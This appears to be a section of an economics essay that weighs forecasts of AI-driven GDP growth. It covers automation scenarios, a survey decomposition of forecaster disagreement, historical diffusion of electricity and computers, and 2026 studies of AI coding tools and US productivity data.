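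Suppose an economy has three units of capital for every worker, and people provide a quarter of the total effort. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the best plan is to put equal effort into each, which means people can fully cover a quarter of them. Once machines can do more than 75 percent of tasks, there are more than enough people for the rest. Some people then work on the same tasks as machines, where an extra machine is as useful as an extra person, and output rises in proportion to capital. For this to continue as capital grows, machines have to be able to do a larger share of tasks, reaching 90 percent when there are nine units of capital per worker.

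Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In one, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth stays close to its pace over the past century. Two others assume full automation, one within 20 years and the other within five, based on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year scenario, growth reaches about 18 percent a year, by Cunningham's account, and wages fall by about 85 percent. In the five-year scenario, output grows 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. In the fourth, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains, so wages collapse and later recover.

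The economy ends up growing at almost the same rate in both AGI scenarios, although one reaches full automation four times as fast. That fits the loop, in which the speed of automation determines when rapid growth starts, while saving and the productivity of capital determine how rapid it is. Korinek summarises the work in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) and says that the scenarios differ mainly in how complex the hardest tasks are. That complexity is an assumption, so the simulations are not evidence that full automation will come within 20 years.

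The argument for a limit on how complex human tasks can be is that the brain has finite computing power, so a large enough machine must be able to do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh note that society might reserve some tasks for people, such as the work of judges or priests, which would have much the same effect as machines being unable to do them. They also find that a fixed supply of some input, such as minerals, can slow growth and eventually end it.

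### Forecasts from the AI industry

Moll and Imas report growth figures of 10 to 15 percent from Amodei and 30 percent from Aschenbrenner. With 35 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the same formula implies that Amodei's range requires between 43 and 57 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital, up to twice the 2019 figure. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires more than three times the 2019 figure. Amodei's range seems far easier to reach, especially if AI workers need little equipment. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has unusually good information about its progress and also a financial interest in high expectations.

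His colleague Jack Clark's growth forecasts have varied widely. In an earlier Conversations with Tyler interview, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent, while others were forecasting 20 to 30 percent. He said he had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but he thought the physical world would be hard to change.

The 44 trillion dollars that Clark later mentioned for 2030 almost certainly comes from Anthropic's economic scenarios, a project he helped to direct. *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in 2030 at 44.4 trillion dollars, in 2025 prices, in its extreme scenario. Because that figure excludes inflation, it implies real growth of about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, rather than the 8 percent it would imply if it were in current dollars. Clark attached conditions to the figure, so it doesn't conflict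 with his earlier forecast.

The scenarios are those of Korinek and colleagues, which the table sets out in more detail. All figures are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
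| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are logarithmic changes, so the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent equals ordinary annual growth of 16.6 percent, which doubles output every 4.5 years. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, followed by rapid adoption. About 10 percent of the 10,980 American adults it surveyed had expectations that matched the extreme scenario, while the median respondent's answers came closest to the substantial scenario.

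The extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth by a different route from Erdil and Besiroglu's. Capital rises 56 percent above its path without AI and GDP only 32 percent, so output per dollar of capital falls by about 15 percent. Growth is fast because AI takes over tasks quickly and the economy adds a lot of new capital to do them. If capital is worth about three and a half times annual output, as in the 2019 figures, the extra capital would cost roughly two years' GDP, and the country would have to build it in less than four years.

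Korinek and colleagues assume a more generous supply of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that most of this capital is computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and can build in a year or two. The State of AI, an online publication, reports one of the paper's own tests of this assumption. Making the supply of capital half as responsive lowers the GDP gain from AI in the extreme scenario from 32.4 percent to 21.3 percent, which is still an enormous boom but about a third smaller.

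The model also leaves out advances in robots, which would make growth faster, and falls in consumer demand, which would make it slower. AI's help with research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario. At least two of the economists who reviewed the model thought this was too low. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

### What could slow the loop down

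**Energy and land.** Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that towns and cities occupy between 1 and 2 percent of habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold before either ran out, even if each unit of output needed as much energy and land as it does today. This is a good answer to the claim that the planet is too small, but it is little help in predicting growth over the next ten years, when the limit is how many power stations and grid connections a country can build.

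Their starting estimate for unforeseen bottlenecks is less favorable to their case. Growth has accelerated about 30-fold since farming began, and they count one new factor that halted the acceleration in that time, the limit on population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance of meeting another such factor before growth speeds up tenfold. They reduce this to between 10 and 33 percent after considering the specific candidates.

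**Time to build.** For the world economy to grow 30 percent a year through accumulation, the stock of factories, chips and power plants has to grow about that fast too. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where output grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. They argue that 30 percent is only double that best rate, and that AI would help with the building. They also find that delays of a few years between spending and finished equipment reduce growth only slightly.

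China is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because it was catching up. It could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, and sell them the goods it made. A world growing at 30 percent would have no richer economy to buy from, and every country would compete for the same transformers and chip-making equipment.

The 15,000-dollar AI worker is only software and chips, so it cannot lay bricks. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at about 100,000 dollars in the mid-2010s. They leave robots out of their estimate because prices may fall a long way as production grows. Adding one such robot to every AI worker cuts output per dollar of capital to about 0.36. With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, growth then falls to about 4 percent. If each robot did three people's shifts, growth would be about 12 percent. The price of robots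 could therefore decide whether growth reaches double digits, and Erdil and Besiroglu list it among the questions whose answers might change their minds.

**Regulation.** Some people who expect growth above 10 percent think AI is more likely to spread despite attempts to control it, as nuclear weapons did, than to be held back by regulation, as nuclear power was. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out both, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

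Those bans failed to keep a technology away from foreigners who wanted it. Restrictions on AI at home, such as requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis, would be easier to enforce because hospitals are much easier to police than smugglers. Erdil and Besiroglu list such rules among the ways regulation could slow growth. Their stronger argument is that countries with looser rules would pull ahead in wealth and military power, which would put pressure on the others to follow, though that might take decades.

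AI may take a long time to get from automating the easiest tasks to automating the hardest, because some tasks may need vastly more computing power than others. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would take at most about 30 to 40 years. They add that even steady automation produces very uneven growth, because each task that machines take over moves workers into a smaller set of remaining tasks.

Suppose machines take over 10 percent of today's tasks every five years, at no cost, and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, growth is 4.3 percent a year in the first five years and 7.6 percent a year in the fifth five-year period. It passes 10 percent only after 30 years. In the ninth period, when people's share of tasks falls from 20 to 10 percent, growth is 32 percent a year.

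## Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The cases for slow, moderate and fast growth make different assumptions about both what AI will be able to do and how the economy works. If people mainly disagree about AI, their growth forecasts should converge once everyone can see what it does, but if they mainly disagree about the economy, some could still forecast 3 percent growth and others 30 percent.

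Cunningham, who collected the fourteen forecasts discussed earlier, writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote that sentence, but their survey leads them to the opposite conclusion.

### The argument that it is about AI

Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. He gives less weight to disagreements about AI's current economic impact, how quickly firms will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones.

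The assumptions behind the forecasts he collected support him. Goldman Sachs, which expects 1.5 extra points of growth, counted only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty and left out outdoor and physical work. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which machines do every task within 20 years. Ten months earlier, Korinek had estimated 2.8 points with Baily and Brynjolfsson, assuming that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and also speed up innovation. The biggest difference between the two estimates was how much work Korinek assumed AI could do.

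In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, whether growth this century is ordinary or explosive depends mostly on how quickly machines improve. Coey remarks that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. An optimist can accept all of its equations and assume that machines improve faster.

*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists five needs that kept coming up in conversations at the Curve conference. Three concern capabilities: better theory, better measurements and detailed models of how capabilities grow. Only one is for more forecasts of economic impacts.

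Published forecasts are a poor test of his claim, though. Korinek and Suh's scenarios, for instance, are not predictions. Each forecast also combines one assumption about AI with one model of the economy, so it is hard to tell which produced the result. A better test is to ask the same people about both AI and the economy.

### Dividing the spread into four parts

Karger and colleagues did this, measuring both kinds of disagreement as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The economists' pooled forecasts for growth to 2030 have a variance of 2.23, the square of a standard deviation of about 1.49 percentage points. Unlike standard deviations, variances from separate sources add up, so the researchers could divide the total into parts.

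They did it in four steps.

1. They fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each respondent's low, central and high growth forecasts, once for the unconditional answers and once for the rapid scenario.
2. They worked out what the respondent must expect if progress is not rapid. Someone who forecasts 2.5 percent overall, and 3.3 percent in a rapid scenario with a 14 percent chance, must expect about 2.4 percent otherwise. This step merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one.
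3. They pooled the respondents. In effect, they picked a scenario at random using the group's probabilities, then a respondent, then a growth rate from that respondent's curve. The variance of the result is the total.
4. They split the total into variance within scenarios and variance between them, and then split each of those into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement among them.

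If Cunningham is right about these respondents, they should disagree more about how likely rapid progress is than about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Averaged over both scenarios, A expects growth of 4.4 percent and B expects 2.8 percent, mainly because they disagree about the chance of rapid progress. That disagreement makes up 11 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios makes up 3 percent. The remaining 86 percent is each forecaster's own uncertainty, mostly about which scenario will happen.

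The real answers look very different. Each row of the table divides one group's total variance in GDP growth forecasts, in percent.

| Group and year | Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | Disagreement about growth within a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Economists, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
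| AI experts, 2030 | 79.7 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| AI experts, 2050 | 65.1 | 31.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 83.1 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 78.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| General public, 2030 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| General public, 2050 | 66.4 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

In every group, most of the spread comes from individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Among economists forecasting 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. The pattern also holds for labour force participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality.

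A simpler comparison, without fitted curves, supports the same conclusion. Karger and colleagues split the economists into two halves by how likely they thought rapid AI progress was. In the rapid scenario, the median growth forecast for 2030 was 3.5 percent among those who thought rapid progress less likely and 3.3 percent among those who thought it more likely. Their unconditional medians were 2.2 and 2.6 percent, respectively, and the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. On the whole, the economists who thought rapid progress more likely did not expect it to do more for growth.

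Only part of the 16.1 percent is disagreement about powerful AI. About two thirds (10.5 points) comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario, where economists may be disagreeing about immigration, ageing or trade policy as much as about AI. The other 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario. That is still a lot for a scenario with a 14 percent chance, because the economists' views of growth differ nearly twice as much there as in the merged scenario.

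### Why the AI part is so small

Disagreement about AI can matter to a growth forecast only if the forecaster thinks AI matters to growth. If *p* is the average probability of rapid progress, and *g* is the gap in average growth between the rapid scenario and the merged one, then

$$\text{variance between scenarios} = p(1-p)\,g^2$$

The economists' gap for 2030 is about one point. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is about 5 percent of the total of 2.23. Disagreement about which scenario will happen is only a fraction of that:

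$$\text{disagreement about which scenario} = \mathrm{Var}(p_i)\,g^2$$

Here Var(*p<sub>i</sub>*) is the variance of the respondents' probabilities. The results imply that economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If rapid progress changes growth by one percentage point, the growth forecasts of two economists whose probabilities differ by 8 points will differ by less than a tenth of a point.

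The gap for 2030 was likely to be small, because the scenarios describe AI only at the end of that year. But even the 2050 results imply a gap of only about 1.4 points.

Because the gap is squared, the answer changes quickly in a group that expects more from AI. The next table changes only the size of the gap, keeping the economists' probabilities and the variance within scenarios at their survey values.

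| Growth added by rapid AI | Variance between scenarios | Disagreement about which scenario | Disagreement about growth within a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 3 points | 34% | 2% | 11% |
| 7 points | 74% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 points | 85% | 5% | 2.5% |

If everyone in the group thought rapid AI would add ten percentage points to growth, the variance between scenarios would rise from 5 to 85 percent of the total. Disagreement about AI would be twice as large as disagreement about the economy. The two would be equal if everyone thought rapid AI would add about seven points. Forecasters' own uncertainty would still account for more than 90 percent of the total, but most of it would now be about AI.

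The survey therefore found a dispute about economics partly because its respondents already agreed that even very capable AI would add little to growth. People who agreed that it would add a lot would disagree mainly about AI.

### Limits of the calculation

**Some disagreement about AI is counted as disagreement about economics.** Merging the slow and moderate scenarios counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about growth within a scenario. Economists disagree much more about how likely the slow scenario is than about the rapid one. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60 percent. A rough correction based on the quartiles and scenario medians, with the scenarios kept separate, would raise disagreement about AI from 0.3 to about 2 percent of the economists' variance for 2030. For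 AI experts in 2050 it would be about 4 percent, because their median growth forecast rises from 2.6 percent in the slow scenario to 4.0 percent in the moderate one. Disagreement about growth would still be several times larger.

The scenarios also combine intellectual and physical work. Two people who imagine the rapid scenario may have different machines in mind, especially if one doubts that the robots will be ready. How much the robots can do makes a large difference, because in Jones and Tonetti's estimates free cognitive work alone raises GDP by a limited amount. Karger and colleagues think these differences had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster cognitive AI and slower robots. But they may have departed by different amounts.

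The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures far more capable AI. In addition, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Someone who expects progress to stop then and someone who expects it to continue for another twenty years can choose the same scenario and give very different growth forecasts for 2050. This may partly explain why the AI experts' disagreement about growth within a scenario doubles between 2030 and 2050.

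**A normal distribution fits a forecast badly when the forecaster sees a small chance of a huge change**, because it is symmetric and leaves almost no room for extreme outcomes. A normal distribution fitted to the AI experts' median answers for 2050 in the rapid scenario (2.3, 5.3 and 9.3 percent) implies a probability of less than one in a million that growth reaches 20 percent.

The fitting can also remove people whose views are consistent. The forecaster in the earlier example sees a 9 percent chance of 30 percent growth, here caused by rapid AI, and gives 2.5 percent as her low, central and high answers. The calculation treats 2.5 percent as her average, which would require growth of −0.2 percent without rapid AI. It would also require a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers would discard her answers as incoherent. They acknowledge that such cases may reflect poorly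 fitting curves rather than muddled beliefs.

For GDP growth, this step removed 7 percent of economists for 2030 and 16 percent for 2050. It removed 22 percent of the AI experts for 2030 and 12.5 percent for 2050, and about 40 percent of the general public in both years. (The main text gives a range of 11 to 21 percent for economists across all questions, which does not match the detailed figures.) In an earlier round of checks, the researchers asked people to reconsider answers that looked inconsistent and removed some that still did. That round lowered the AI experts' 2030 median for the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.7 percent.

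**The 10 percent cap limits how much AI can matter.** Growth without rapid progress is a little over 2 percent, so capping growth at 10 percent keeps the gap between the two scenarios below 8 points, even if everyone expects 30 percent growth with rapid progress. The two kinds of disagreement are equal when the gap is 7 points, only just below that limit. The AI experts' pooled forecasts reach the cap at their 90th percentile.

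Removing the cap would not necessarily help Cunningham's argument, however. If a quarter of a group expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario and the rest expected 4 percent, their forecasts for that scenario would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. That would be a very large disagreement about economics, and the cap would hide most of it.

**The sample includes few people with the views common among AI optimists.** Only 27 respondents worked at AI companies, and Karger and colleagues say their sample may not represent those in the industry with the most extreme beliefs about capabilities. They also suggest that the historical growth figures on the survey screen may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates, which would narrow the gap between scenarios.

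None of these limits seems large enough to reverse the result for the economists who answered, because disagreement about AI would have to be many times larger to match disagreement about economics. The limits matter much more if the result is applied to the wider public debate, where the 30 percent forecasts come from.

### Where each answer holds

Some disputes are clearly about economics because both sides assume the same AI capabilities. In *The Great Inflection*, Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist who co-wrote the case for explosive growth, debate what would happen to growth once AI can do most of the cognitive work that people now do. Showing that the technology will arrive sooner would not settle their argument. Survey respondents were similarly split within each group when asked to assume the rapid scenario. About 23 percent of economists, 29 percent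 of superforecasters and 36 percent of AI experts expected growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 under that scenario.

Other disputes look economic but are partly about AI. Acemoglu's lower estimate depends on whether AI can learn tasks with no clear measure of success, which is a question about the technology. Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu's scepticism can be partly reconciled with the optimism of some growth theorists. Both sides agree on the theoretical mechanisms but assume very different amounts of AI progress.

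Many people in the public debate disagree about both how likely rapid AI progress is and how much it would add to growth, and these differences multiply. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI a 14 percent chance and thinks it would add 1 percentage point to growth, while an employee of an AI company gives it an 80 percent chance and thinks it would add 10. The table shows the expected extra growth for each combination of views.

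| Chance of rapid AI | If it adds 1 point | If it adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 0.8 points | 8 points |

The economist's forecast (top left) is 0.14 points and the employee's (bottom right) is 8. If the economist adopted only the employee's view of AI, the forecast would rise to 0.8, and adopting only the employee's view of the economy would raise it to 1.4. About three quarters of the gap between the two forecasts closes only when both views change, so it can't be attributed to either disagreement alone.

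Cunningham's answer fits people who accept the right-hand column, where raising the chance from 14 to 80 percent adds 6.6 percentage points to expected growth. Most of the economists surveyed are in the left-hand column, where the same change adds about two thirds of a point.

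## How fast firms adopt AI, and how much of it reaches output

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists most often gave slow diffusion as the reason very capable AI would add little to growth. A technology that eventually makes the economy 20 percent larger adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if firms take ten years to adopt it, 0.9 points if they take twenty, and less than half a point if they take forty.

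### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got little out of electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and owners built new ones only as the old ones wore out.

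Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In the mid-1990s, productivity growth in the American nonfarm business sector rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3. This was a bigger jump than in Aghion and Bunel's figures, and the gain lasted about a decade. Firms that got a return on their computers had usually also reorganised their work, trained people and let lower-level staff make more decisions.

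AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took 40 years to absorb and computers took 20, but cites no source. In a 2010 study cited by Karger and colleagues, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, on average. That average is a poor guide to how long American firms will take to adopt AI, because it includes many poor countries and measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Their finding that newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones did is more useful.

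### Why AI might spread faster

Companies sell AI as software, so a firm with computers and an internet connection can start using it the same day, without a new building. The AI company can also upgrade the model overnight under the same subscription, while a factory that installed a motor in 1905 had to buy a new motor to get a better one.

AI may also speed up its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that AI, unlike electricity, could do compliance work and shorten regulatory approvals. If a bank can't use AI on most of its calls because its records are in old software, an AI system might write the code that connects that software to the AI handling the calls.

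But AI can't shorten every delay by doing more work. Before a hospital lets AI read scans on its own, regulators have to approve it as a medical device, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and somebody has to be liable when it misses a tumour. AI can prepare the application, but it can't make regulators meet more often. Health care is about a tenth of GDP in rich countries, so delays there hold back a large part of the economy.

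### Adoption and revenue in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. About 18 percent said they did in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach half of American firms in early 2031. If it keeps growing at the same proportional rate, it will reach half in spring 2029. Both dates are much sooner than one would expect from the history of electricity.

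If any use of AI counts as adoption, a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption is growing rapidly among firms and consumers, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

The consulting firm McKinsey found in its August 2026 survey that 40 percent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. This is some evidence that AI use is growing faster than its benefits, but profit is an imperfect measure of those benefits. If every insurer cuts the cost of handling claims by 10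 percent and competition lowers premiums by the amount saved, no insurer earns more, although the industry needs fewer resources. The share reporting an effect could also stay flat while the effect grew at companies that already had one.

Revenue at the AI companies has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that its annualised revenue passed 20 billion dollars in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near 70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures is audited, and annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, so it can overstate what a company will earn. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI developers have grown, writing that they now make up a "noticeable fraction" of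 the software industry's output.

Taken at face value, the two companies' sales figures come to about 135 billion dollars a year, or 0.4 percent of US GDP, though many of their customers are abroad. Customers could gain several times what they pay, or nothing. If each dollar spent on AI saved two dollars of other costs, the net saving would be about 0.4 percent of GDP. Customers who are still experimenting may be saving much less.

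### Software, from task to output

Programmers use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, and they leave a record of each stage of their work. That makes software a good place to test the weak-link argument that slow tasks hold back the gains from fast ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that colleagues have checked and added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much.

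The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of that rise. Developers who took up AI early were already much more productive, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of AI depends on how strict these comparisons are.

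| Comparison | Average gain since starting to use AI | Gain at April 2026 levels of use |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, allowing for one company-wide change in June 2025 | 42% | 72% |
| Before and after, allowing for company-wide changes every month | 22% | 46% |
| Only against colleagues who had not yet started (two methods) | 14% and 18% | not estimated |

He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 46 percent. Neither estimate in the last row is statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers think the methods behind those two estimates understate the gain, because almost everyone at the company began using AI much more heavily in early 2026, and a method that removes changes that affected everyone at once also removes much of AI's effect. That is a fair defence, but it makes the size of the gain depend on an assumption about what else changed that spring.

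At one company, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12 percent. The rest of the gain came as developers used it more, and the estimated effect reached a doubling of output only after nine months. If other firms are similar, a survey that counts firms when they first use AI will record adoption well before most of the effect on output appears. From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. An AI company's revenue can therefore grow much faster than its customers' output.

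The researchers found little sign that people inflated the number of pull requests, though a target based on that count gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The extra code then had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company dealt with this mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Optimists can cite this as a case where AI took only months to clear a bottleneck it had created. It is less certain whether AI review worked, because although developers did not reverse a larger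 share of changes, He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain.

The study describes its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, since the company was keen on AI and had many new projects. The gain was 44 percent in code begun since 2022 and 12 percent in older code, though the second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Much of the world's important software is old. The study counts code without measuring its value, so it can't show whether the company sold more software or its customers got a better product.

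### How much of the code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who publish code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software projects. They paired each developer who started using an AI tool with one who was equally active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without leaving a trace. They compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

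There were three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request. The table shows the gains from the first two kinds at each stage of production. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

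| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding the separate estimates for all three tools gives the paper's headline figures of 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through all three steps. The release total includes no effect from autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves.

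People often try a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, which would make any tool look good. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a software packaging tool that may itself be useful, raised them by about 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for interactive agents. Timing may therefore explain some of the measured gain from agents, but probably not most of it.

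From how the gains shrink from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed to carry it to the next. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, but it is a different elasticity, which describes steps within one industry. The estimate uses only the autocomplete figures, in a model that Demirer and colleagues call highly stylised. The model's predictions of how interactive agents would affect files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. They think this is because agents also help with the later stages, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents improve.

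Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software in app stores. Developers had been adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's store, and by April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, and new Android apps recovered from a long decline. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier months' new apps had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

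The new apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but users may have no more time or attention to give them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is at least as bad a sign for growth, because better coding tools wouldn't fix the problem. But it applies mainly to consumer apps, which compete for people's fixed amount of free time. A program that a firm writes for its own use, such as one to schedule its lorries, doesn't need to attract downloads.

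The study misses that kind of software. It covers public projects and app stores, but not most of the programs that businesses write for themselves or sell to each other. The release figures also include only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool, so they exclude anyone who shipped a first product with AI's help. The average for interactive agents also combines very different results. Releases rose 29 percent among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, and hardly at all among those who adopted the agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

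Neither study settles whether output keeps rising as AI models improve after purchase. Demirer and colleagues found that gains from agents followed the dates of major model launches. In a similar test by He and colleagues, a made-up launch date in a month with no new model showed as large an effect as the real dates. At the company they studied, models improved and use increased at the same time.

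Even large gains in software would add little to US GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so producing 30 percent more of it with the same people and machines would add about 0.6 percent at today's prices. The gain would be smaller if buyers had little use for the extra software and prices fell. For AI to raise growth by several percentage points, other industries would need similar gains, including ones that keep far fewer records of what their workers do.

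### The productivity statistics

Labour productivity in the US nonfarm business sector grew 2.2 percent in 2025, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent, and hours worked barely changed. Economists had expected productivity growth of 2.8 percent, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

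One good quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence, partly because the BLS revises its estimates. It cut its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported, and raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Growth over a full year is a steadier measure. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, well below the quarterly rate of 3.6 percent.

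Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. That 0.7-point increase is about half the speed-up that came with computers in the late 1990s. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth in the latest year was no higher than the average since 2019, although far more firms now use AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI and that AI's effect on productivity is small so far. The figures can't rule out that those causes have faded and AI has taken their place, but nobody has produced good evidence that this has happened.

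Output per hour can also rise because firms stop adding workers for reasons unrelated to technology. American employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2.0 million in 2024. In an earlier report, Mutikani writes that economists blamed trade and immigration policies, which reduced demand for workers and their supply. Firms investing in AI were also unsure how many people they would need. The data-centre boom raises output too.

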